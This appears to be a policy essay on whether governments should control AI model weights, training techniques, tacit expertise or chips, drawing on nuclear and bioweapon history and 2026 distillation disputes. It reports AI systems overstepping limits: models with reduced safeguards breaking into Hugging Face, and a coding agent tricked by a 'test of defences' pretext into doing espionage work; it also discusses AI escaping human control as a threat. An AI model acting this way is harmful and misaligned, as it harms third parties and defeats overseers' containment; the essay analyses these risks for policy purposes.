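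Britain should have had the easiest time building a bomb, since more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos and helped write a manual from memory, but it took longer than the Soviets, who had only documents. None of the mission's members knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The British also never found a way to stop their explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Stalin had given the Soviet project enormous priority, while the British project had to compete with other departments for skilled staff.

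That comparison shows that the number of years is a poor measure of skill. Every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium, which cost far more than designing the weapon. Nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken.

Iraq provides a better test, because it could buy so much. From the mid-1970s it acquired furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and relevant computer programs, largely from Western companies, and it thoroughly searched the open literature. It still had no bomb in 1991. An Israeli air raid had destroyed its route to plutonium, but inspectors also blamed a lack of skilled personnel. The planned core was so close to going off by itself that one inspector feared a fall from a desk could trigger it.

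Everyone in the table succeeded, apparently at the first test, which counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. The Livermore laboratory in California failed in its first two tests despite full access to Los Alamos documents, but it had deliberately chosen an untried design. A later Livermore experiment also counts against their argument. In 1964 the laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and within about three years they had a design that experts considered credible, though they did not have to build it. The former Los Alamos designer Theodore Taylor went further and argued that anyone with stolen plutonium could make a crude bomb around a pair of kitchen mixing bowls, though he later put more weight on the skills required.

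MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a program without necessarily stopping it. Dennis agrees that a program without such knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The evidence supports this claim fairly well, but it is much weaker than the claim that outsiders cannot learn the skill. It implies that controlling tacit expertise is more useful for preserving a lead than for permanently keeping a weapon out of everyone's hands.

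### Biological weapons

Nuclear weapons require scarce materials, while dangerous microbes are much easier to find. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that security experts have wrongly applied the nuclear model to biology, where the harder part is acquiring the knowledge. In a podcast described by George Mason University (2024), she adds that even someone who thoroughly understands a microbe's civilian uses cannot easily turn it into a weapon.

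Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, draws on the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs and on the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo (Adalja, 2015, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*). It also uses interviews with people who worked in the Soviet and American programs. In the Soviet program, rigid planning, shortages and secrecy led staff to focus on following procedure, and some faked results. The American program was poorly coordinated and repeatedly reorganized. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over a Tokyo neighborhood in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain.

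Secrecy made all of this worse. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found that covert programs face tighter limits on how knowledge spreads among their staff. A secret AI project would probably have the same trouble, as would a laboratory that adopted RAND's stricter compartments.

"Failed" is too strong a word for the Soviet program, however. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, praise the book but cite a report that the Soviet Union made hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria despite its inefficiencies. Lynn Eden, who introduced the discussion, also asked whether the argument would hold for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that is much easier to use than its predecessors. Adalja had never found a satisfactory answer when audiences asked why no large biological attack had occurred, and was persuaded that the book supplied one. But the absence of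 attacks could also mean that few groups want to carry one out. And a moderately skilled group can fail at one weapon and succeed at another. Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a nerve gas, and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

### How much of training a model is tacit

Nobody has done for AI what Collins did for lasers, so the evidence consists mainly of practitioners' accounts and the records of new laboratories.

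In 2022 Meta released the log its engineers had kept while training the language model OPT-175B. Over two months they restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. When training became unstable, they often went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step. A reader can learn from the log what they did, but would still have to judge when to do it.

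Google's engineers had a similar experience that year with their PaLM model, whose error jumped on about twenty occasions during training. They restarted from roughly 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of text. This worked, but the same batches caused no jump at another stage of training, so bad text was not the cause. The remedy counts as technique because it can be stated in a sentence. However, Google could not fully explain why it worked, so an engineer training a different model would have to test whether it worked there too.

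Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 about colleagues who could make "yolo runs" succeed. Researchers are usually advised to test one change at a time. In a yolo run, they make many changes at once and rely on intuition to choose the settings and foresee problems. This intuition is close to what weapons designers called judgement. Like those designers, AI researchers benefit from the belief that their skill is rare. Some of what was intuition in 2022 is probably now built into the leading laboratories' software.

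New laboratories with experienced staff have caught up quickly. Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, started the company in 2021 and released their first public model in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in April 2023, and five months later it released a small model that outperformed a Meta model almost twice its size. These cases fit the idea that people take expertise with them when they change employers, but they do not prove it, because the founders also remembered their former employers' techniques, had read the same papers as everyone else, and could raise money for chips on their reputations.

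DeepSeek is the main case on the other side. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned from overseas. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution later found that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work, though about a quarter had some American experience. The company started in 2023, published its first models that autumn, and matched leading American models on several benchmarks little more than a year later. Its parent, a hedge fund, had spent years running large clusters of chips, so the team did not begin as novices. But DeepSeek seems to have built most of its expertise through practice rather than by hiring from American laboratories.

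Moonshot falls in between. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked with Google researchers before returning to China. Any transfer of expertise happened years before American officials would have thought to stop it.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. The narrowing reflects chips, published methods and talent, but it would be hard to explain if training a competitive model required ten years of apprenticeship.

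AI developers can learn faster than weapons designers could because they get far more practice. A nuclear test was expensive and destroyed most of the instruments near it, whereas an AI team can run thousands of small experiments and inspect each one. Large runs are scarcer, and experience probably matters most in them. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power gets fewer chances to see a large run go wrong, so chip controls also slow the growth of tacit expertise. It seems fair to guess that a lack of experienced staff would delay a well-funded team with enough chips by a year or two.

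### Teams and individuals

Companies pay as if individual researchers could determine their success. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, a March 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. The essay argues that this is a poor use of money, since teams produce the most important science and good institutions outlast their members. Its evidence comes largely from citation counts and Nobel laureates, and may not apply to a training run. The essay is also partly a plea for universities, which cannot match such pay.

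The theory of tacit knowledge gives this view some support. In a review of Collins's later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Taber explains that Collins came to see an important kind of tacit knowledge as belonging to a society rather than to any one person. Something similar may be true of a laboratory, where one person knows the data, another knows the chips, and a third knows whom to ask, so that anyone who leaves takes only part of the knowledge.

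Meta's experience is consistent with that. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that the company spent heavily to attract leading researchers but soon lost several of them, some to OpenAI. In 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Thinking Machines, a well-funded start-up, lost four co-founders in a year. Such departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay, so they may hurt the original laboratory more than they help its rival.

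### Licences, prosecutions and exit bans

The deemed export rule is the oldest American tool for controlling what people learn. It has little effect on AI training because it applies only to technology on the control list, which has no general entry for training methods. It matters more to companies that design advanced chips, because their technology is listed.

In October 2022 BIS targeted chipmaking more directly, barring "US persons" from supporting the production of advanced chips at Chinese factories without a licence, even if everything they worked on was foreign. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Chinese plants within days, and the Dutch firm ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship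 at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who had to leave their jobs or break the law.

The rule disrupted Chinese factories, but its effect on their progress is less clear. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, though the manufacturer had developed much of the process before the rule. Gerald Yin, an American citizen who founded one of China's leading toolmakers, later resumed Chinese nationality. Someone with deep roots in China can escape a rule based on citizenship by giving up their American citizenship, and the United States then has no further authority over them.

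Prosecutors can also charge individuals, but mostly those who take files. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working with two Chinese start-ups, Ding had pasted company documents into a note-taking program, converted them to PDFs and uploaded more than a thousand files to a personal account. The files contained know-how about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one system. If Ding had quit and gone to China, taking only ten years' experience with him, prosecutors would have had no case, since American courts generally treat an employee's ordinary skill as the employee's own.

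Private lawsuits have the same limit. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, advises companies to watch valuable employees who are selling shares or attending interviews, and to check their computer logs when they leave. This would catch a copied file, but not what an employee remembers. Apple is testing how far the law covers such knowledge with a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract secrets from job applicants, according to Axios, which reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI.

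A contract can forbid people to join a competitor for a time, but California, where most leading American laboratories are based, enforces almost none of these clauses. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff not to work for rivals for up to a year. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, so a year is long enough for much of what a person knows to go out of date.

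Visa rules apply before a person has acquired the expertise. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military, and the State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first few months. Nobody has shown how much this held back Chinese research. Some of those students presumably learned the same things in China or Europe.

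China's limits do the opposite and keep people in. Even before the restrictions of 2026, American news outlets reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. A researcher who stays in China cannot join an American laboratory or accidentally reveal information at a conference abroad, but also learns less about what others are doing. Since Chinese laboratories have published many of their methods, the government may worry more about losing researchers than about losing their secrets. The effects of these limits are not yet known.

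### Listing people instead of skills

The Pentagon could not write useful entries for techniques, and tacit expertise is even harder to describe. None of the controls on people describes the expertise itself. BIS forbade Americans to help a specified kind of factory, and China restricted people at particular companies. Officials can apply such rules without understanding the skill involved. But the rules also catch many people who know nothing important, which is serious because they restrict a person's freedom to work or travel.

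Such rules do not stop experts from moving between laboratories in the same country. That is acceptable if the aim is to keep a national lead, but it leaves a large gap for safety, because a careless American company can hire from a careful one.

Restrictions may also drive away the people they are supposed to keep. In 1950 American officials withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, on suspicion of Communist ties. They then stopped him from leaving the country for five years, partly in the hope that his knowledge would become outdated. He went to China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018, investigated many academics of Chinese descent. Yu Xie and colleagues estimated that departures of scientists of Chinese descent from the United States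 rose by 75 percent afterwards, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China.

The United States has more to lose from this than China does. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. So far most seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. A control that led even a fifth of such people to leave could easily transfer more expertise than it protected. Smaller countries have less choice. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, states without a frontier developer cannot realistically control where AI talent works.

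Governments can also pay people to stay. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western officials feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, so in the 1990s they set up a center in Moscow to fund the scientists' civilian research. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, but that those with Western grants were less willing. The feared exodus seems to have been limited. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where would-be nuclear states found their workforce if they were not hiring former Soviet designers. Grants would do little to keep an AI researcher who has an offer of $250 million, but they might work for the many more who earn ordinary salaries.

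### Slow to teach and hard to steal

The best argument for targeting tacit expertise is that it takes a long time to acquire. A thief can take model weights in hours and a short technique in seconds. To acquire a team's tacit expertise, a rival has to hire several of its members, give them chips and colleagues, and wait while they teach. Recruitment on that scale is hard to hide, since people travel on passports and their families and former colleagues notice when they leave. Tacit expertise therefore does better than weights or techniques on traceability, which is one part of the 1991 panel's controllability test.

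The argument is strong for bulk theft but weaker for slow losses. An expert can advise a foreign team by video call without moving, and someone who leaves legally for a better job is not stealing anything. A few experts may also be enough to help a rival avoid the worst mistakes. It also helps a rival to know that a task is possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that after Hiroshima, every later bomb project knew its goal was achievable, and no control on experts could have kept that secret.

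This friction can delay a state or company that wants to train its own frontier model, but it does almost nothing against a criminal group that downloads a finished one. The delay will also shrink if AI systems take over the experts' judgement, as some of the experts expect. Axios reports that researchers are accepting large offers now partly because they worry that AI will soon do more of their work.

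## When the product carries the know-how

The Bucy report recommended freeing most products from export controls because its task force thought that buying a product taught the buyer little about how to make one. This argument fits language models poorly. A customer who pays to query a model can train another model on its answers. Some models can also do part of the work of AI research, so anyone who holds their weights has some of the skill that laboratories could once get only from people.

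### What a student gains from its teacher

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. To train a model to solve hard mathematics problems without a teacher, a developer has to collect problems with known answers, let the model attempt them many times, and reward the attempts that succeed. With a teacher, the developer can instead collect the teacher's worked solutions and train the student to produce similar ones. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to get a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large one.

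The student model can learn abilities shown in the teacher's answers, but its developer does not learn how to make a teacher. The answers contain no record of how the teacher's developer filtered the training text, which behavior it rewarded or which runs it abandoned. They also don't provide a data centre or engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can partly infer a model's architecture from its outputs and response times, but these hints fall far short of a training recipe.

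How much ability passes to a student model depends heavily on that model. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the results competitive with ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and had closed little of the gap on tasks the training examples did not cover well.

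Stronger students have since done much better. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a capable open-weight model on 1,000 problems that a Google model had reasoned through. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the student's score on a 30-question mathematics exam rose from 27 to 50 percent. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the student presumably had most of the ability already and learned from the examples how to use it.

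In January 2025, DeepSeek published a direct comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind its own reasoning model R1, and that copy scored 47 percent on the same exam. Another copy, trained on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help, scored 73 percent. Distillation was cheaper and more effective for a model of this size, but DeepSeek's researchers thought that going beyond the frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Further training can take a student model past its teacher, but the developer then needs good methods of its own.

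### The accusations of 2026

DeepSeek was copying its own model in that experiment, but the 2026 dispute was about companies copying a competitor's. In February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and said they had created 24,000 fraudulent accounts and held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

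The American government took up the charge on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier models. The memorandum promised to share information with the laboratories and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that the memorandum described the copies as similar models that sell for less but lack the full capabilities of the originals.

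More accusations followed. In June, in a letter obtained by Reuters, Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba for the largest distillation campaign it had yet seen. On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of the same (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

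China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. Its spokesperson said distillation was a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). An analysis from Fudan University attributed the campaign to American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June letter. The article quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

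The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. The accusers are mostly competitors of the accused, and they have published totals rather than records an outsider could check. Just Security, which favors sanctions, concedes that the debate has so far rested on disclosures by the targeted laboratories.

The most specific accusation is also the hardest to assess. In July, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in building Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Because of the suspension in June, customers had used Fable 5 for less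 than four weeks in total when Kratsios spoke. So if Moonshot relied on the public product, Fable's answers could have influenced the last stages of K3's training but hardly the long first stage.

Anthropic's February figures also suggest that distillation mainly helps with later training. If an average exchange produced 1,000 word fragments, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion fragments in the first stage of training alone, about 900 times as many. But 16 million is 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment with R1, so the campaigns were easily large enough to matter.

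None of these disclosures measures how much distillation improved the Chinese models. EconoTimes notes that they do not quantify its role in China's AI sector, and Just Security notes that the public record does not show how central it is to any one laboratory. A victim can count the questions a competitor asked, but it cannot see the model the competitor would have built without the answers. The House bill would require officials to investigate this, which seems sensible before imposing sanctions. Controlled experiments like DeepSeek's are a better guide for now, though they probably overstate the gains from distillation between rivals. A company that distils its own model can see all of the teacher's reasoning, whereas OpenAI, for one, has shown customers only a summary.

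### Reverse engineering without understanding

Distillation does not contradict a literal reading of Bucy's premise about reverse engineering, because a company that distils Claude does not learn how Anthropic trained it. But the Defense Science Board's task force acknowledged that a follower could learn from passive contact with a product which approaches were worth its resources. OpenAI's first reasoning model helped competitors in this way.

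The task force's conclusion, that officials could judge a product simply by what it let the buyer do, does not hold for AI models. A Soviet buyer of a Western minicomputer could calculate with it but still needed a factory to make another. The buyer of a model's answers already has the equivalent of that factory, chips and training software, and can use the answers to train another model. The buyer can then get part of the original model's capability without any of the know-how that the controls were guarding, so an estimate of a model's usefulness has to include its usefulness for training other models.

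Some of the old friction remains, since the student model's developer needs a good base model and the chips to train it. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes this connection and asks the government to address distillation and access to advanced chips together. The friction is weaker for companies further down the chain. According to an analysis cited by Just Security, capabilities taken by a few Chinese laboratories spread to others through published techniques and open-weight releases, so sanctions on those laboratories would not reach everyone who benefits.

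Someone who has a model's weights can learn more than someone who has only its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can expose some of the algorithmic innovations behind a model. For example, the weights file shows the exact architecture, though not the failed designs that preceded it. A weights file is therefore easier to learn from than the products Bucy had in mind, even before anyone asks the model about AI research.

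### Models that do AI research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect assessing itself. Claude may also have led the easier tasks, in which case its share of the progress would be smaller than 26 percent.

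METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from August to October with access to internal data and staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. Most of this came from AI helping researchers. METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

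These estimates mix programming with judgement, which only experienced staff were supposed to have. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure judgement separately in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new research problems, on topics such as choosing training text and fine-tuning models. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A second model, the same in every attempt, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall.

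Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on their topic, then worked under the same limits as the models, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The score, called a compute multiplier, is

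m = (chip time the expert needs to reach a result) / (chip time the model needs to reach the same result).

A model scores 2 if it gets as far in 20 hours as the expert got in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Since December 2025, the best models' score has doubled about every three months. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

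The acceleration is in how quickly models reach a good result. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored chip time and compared only final results, they found a doubling every 14.6 months and no sign of a recent acceleration.

They also checked 540 of the models' chosen solutions for originality. Most adjusted a known recipe or combined published parts, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions contained no new components either. Of these, 20 percent adjusted a known recipe, 72 percent combined published parts and 8 percent modified a known part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for invention, in which case the test cannot show whether the models or the experts are better at it.

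The experts kept one advantage that looks a lot like tacit expertise. The best of them first measured how much results varied between repeats of the same run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it was more likely to treat a chance improvement as a real one. Models are also learning to predict how an experiment will turn out, which is close to the intuition that experienced researchers describe. When predicting the results of 1,173 experiments, the best model's error was about halfway between that of a naive guess and the lowest error that random variation allows.

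### What the holder of the weights has, and still lacks

If a model can choose experiments well, a thief can use its weights to find new techniques, so securing the weights also secures know-how. Retaining staff protects less than before, because a rival that cannot hire experienced researchers may get some of their judgement from the weights and can run many copies of the model. Scher adds that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers. Scher proposes tighter company security and rules on releasing weights to limit the spread of models that can do AI research, but doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state.

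A rival may not need a model's weights. A customer who repeatedly brings new research problems to a hosted model gets something close to active transfer, except that none of the seller's engineers takes part. On Bucy's ranking, access to a research-capable model is closer to consulting, which his industries rated medium to high, than to the sale of a finished product. The seller can at least stop further transfer by closing the account, which it cannot do once someone has the weights.

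If open-weight models trail by three months in this skill, as they do on general benchmarks, and the skill doubles every three months, the best open-weight model would score about half of 2.3, which is roughly the best expert's score. With a six-month lag, it would score about 0.6. This is a rough extrapolation from one study, but it suggests the judgement TasteVal measures will not stay scarce for long.

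It is much less certain that this judgement amounts to the expertise of a frontier laboratory. TasteVal's problems came with a fast, reliable score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance. The experts never tried the harder version, and they might have done worse on it too. The study also set the problems in advance and ran everything on one chip, so it could not test the ability to pick a problem worth solving or to rescue a run on thousands of chips.

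The evidence is weaker for judgement that is harder to check. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs that experienced researchers had also judged. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance and an estimated 77 percent agreement among humans. Models may be closing this gap too. In an internal Anthropic test of deciding what to do next at difficult points in real research, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

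Claude also does its research inside a company with enormous computing resources, unpublished results to build on, and researchers who notice when it goes wrong. A thief who took the weights would get none of these. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 programming sessions, found that people still made most decisions about what to do, and that Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew the subject well. If the same is true of research, stolen weights would help an experienced team more than a novice one, and experts would remain worth guarding for as long as models need direction.

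### A keystone that can be copied

Keystone equipment, such as the grinders that the Soviet Union bought to make bearings, let buyers make products they could not design. It gave them none of the background to a design, such as the reasons for it or the alternatives, but Bucy's task force still wanted it controlled. By the same reasoning, an official who accepted Bucy's case for controlling know-how should put the weights of a research-capable model on the short list of controlled products.

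Comparing weights to keystone equipment understates what weights can do, even apart from how easily they can be copied. A model can describe the reasons for an experiment and the alternatives it rejected, which is the kind of know-how that keystone equipment, such as a grinder, did not convey. The closest equivalent in 1976 was computer-controlled machinery, which the task force thought gave a factory a base for developing new skills. A model can do considerably more than that by helping to train its successor.

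Like a grinder, though, a model is a keystone only for a buyer who has everything else needed for production. A company with plenty of chips and few experienced researchers would gain the most from it. A company with good researchers and too few chips would still be short of chips, although it could get more out of them with a model whose multiplier is 2.3, meaning that it reaches in 40 hours a result for which the best expert needed 92.

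## Matching the target to the safety aim

How useful it is to guard weights, techniques or experts depends on the threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) identifies three: rogue actors such as terrorists, rival states, and AI systems that escape human control. A control that works well against one of these can be almost useless against another.

### Small groups

A small group can run a frontier model but cannot train one, so a training recipe or an experienced engineer would be of little use to it. It needs the finished weights or access to a model that someone else runs. For this aim, the weights matter most, as long as no open-weight model offers the same ability.

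Guarding the weights also means that attackers must use the model through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor them. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group running an espionage campaign through its coding agent. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as a test of defences, then used it for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Because the group never held the weights, Anthropic could watch the campaign and close the accounts. With a stolen copy, the operators could have continued unobserved. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose screening users' requests as well as securing the weights, much as companies that synthesise DNA refuse orders for known pathogens.

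Some dangerous models are small enough for such a group to train on its own. The think tank CNAS (2024) warned that developers could build models for a single sensitive application fairly cheaply on uncontrolled hardware, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers. The main constraints on building such a model are more likely to be specialised data and subject expertise, and guarding frontier weights doesn't restrict access to either.

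### Rival states

A state that can train its own models gains less from a stolen model than from techniques and experienced staff, which it can use on every later model. A stolen model that can do research is an exception.

Recent evidence from China suggests that closing off sources of capability slows a rival. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter partly attributed the delay to better American safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. The review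 found that Chinese developers had been working on increasingly sophisticated ways to distill American models, partly to offset the chip controls.

While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a 750-billion-parameter model, and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times as large. If that claim holds up, a home-grown technique replaced some of what the company could not get from abroad.

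Slowing a rival state can also make AI less safe, because a developer that falls behind has a reason to skip tests in order to catch up.

### Systems that nobody can control

Export controls do little about this danger, which can start with a developer that already has everything it needs. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which had reduced their safeguards for a test and not isolated them properly. Export licences for weights, techniques or experts would not have prevented the break-in, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe as a failure of containment and deployment.

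Keeping the number of capable developers small helps somewhat. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 2 percent chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 percent. If export controls kept two followers out of the field, it would fall to 5.9 percent. Most of the risk would remain, and the real reduction would probably be smaller, because the controls would not restrict the developers with the strongest systems.

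To do more than this, a government has to restrict its own laboratories. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty they drafted therefore covers every country.

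The ratings in this table are judgements of how much a control would achieve if it worked, leaving aside how hard it would be to enforce.

| Aim | Weights | Techniques | Tacit expertise | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop misuse by small groups | High: they can run a finished model but not train one | Low to medium: training methods need a data centre, but tricks for improving a downloaded model do not | Low: running a model takes ordinary engineering skill | Low: a few rented servers are enough |
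| Slow rival states | Medium: a stolen model saves months, or more if it can do research | High: a good method improves every later model | Medium to high: experienced staff save a well-funded team perhaps a year or two | High: chips limit how much a state can train and how many copies it can run |
| Delay systems nobody can control | Low: theft adds one more careless developer, but the leader keeps its own copy | Low for exports alone; high if the leader also stops, since better methods undermine any limit on computing | Low: the experts can build such a system at home | Low for exports alone; high as a limit on everyone, because inspectors can count chips |

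### Chips as keystone equipment

The last column gives a rival answer to the choice between artifacts and know-how, which is to control the hardware that training depends on. In an argument published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, David Feith calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint". Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, since states that secured uranium could limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

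Bucy's Defense Science Board task force defined keystone equipment as the only specialised machine that a production line needs. Chips come close to meeting this definition for a Chinese laboratory, because China has electricity, buildings, capable engineers and a large published literature on training methods. Feith notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that limited access to advanced chips is their major constraint.

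AI chips differ from the Soviet grinders in the quantity needed. A few grinders would have been enough, so one careless supplier could have defeated an embargo. A frontier laboratory needs tens of thousands of chips and has to keep replacing them with newer ones, so a smuggled crate adds only a little to its capacity. A chip control can therefore tolerate more leaks than a grinder embargo could have. The machines that make advanced chips are more like the grinders. ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, though a chip factory also needs plenty of other specialised equipment.

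Chips do well on the first condition of the 1991 panel's controllability test, which is that there are few suppliers. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, citing Stanford's AI Index, attributes 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025 to chips from three American companies, Nvidia (67 percent), Google (18 percent) and Amazon (11 percent). New suppliers cannot appear quickly either, because manufacturing capacity takes years to build, as CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) points out.

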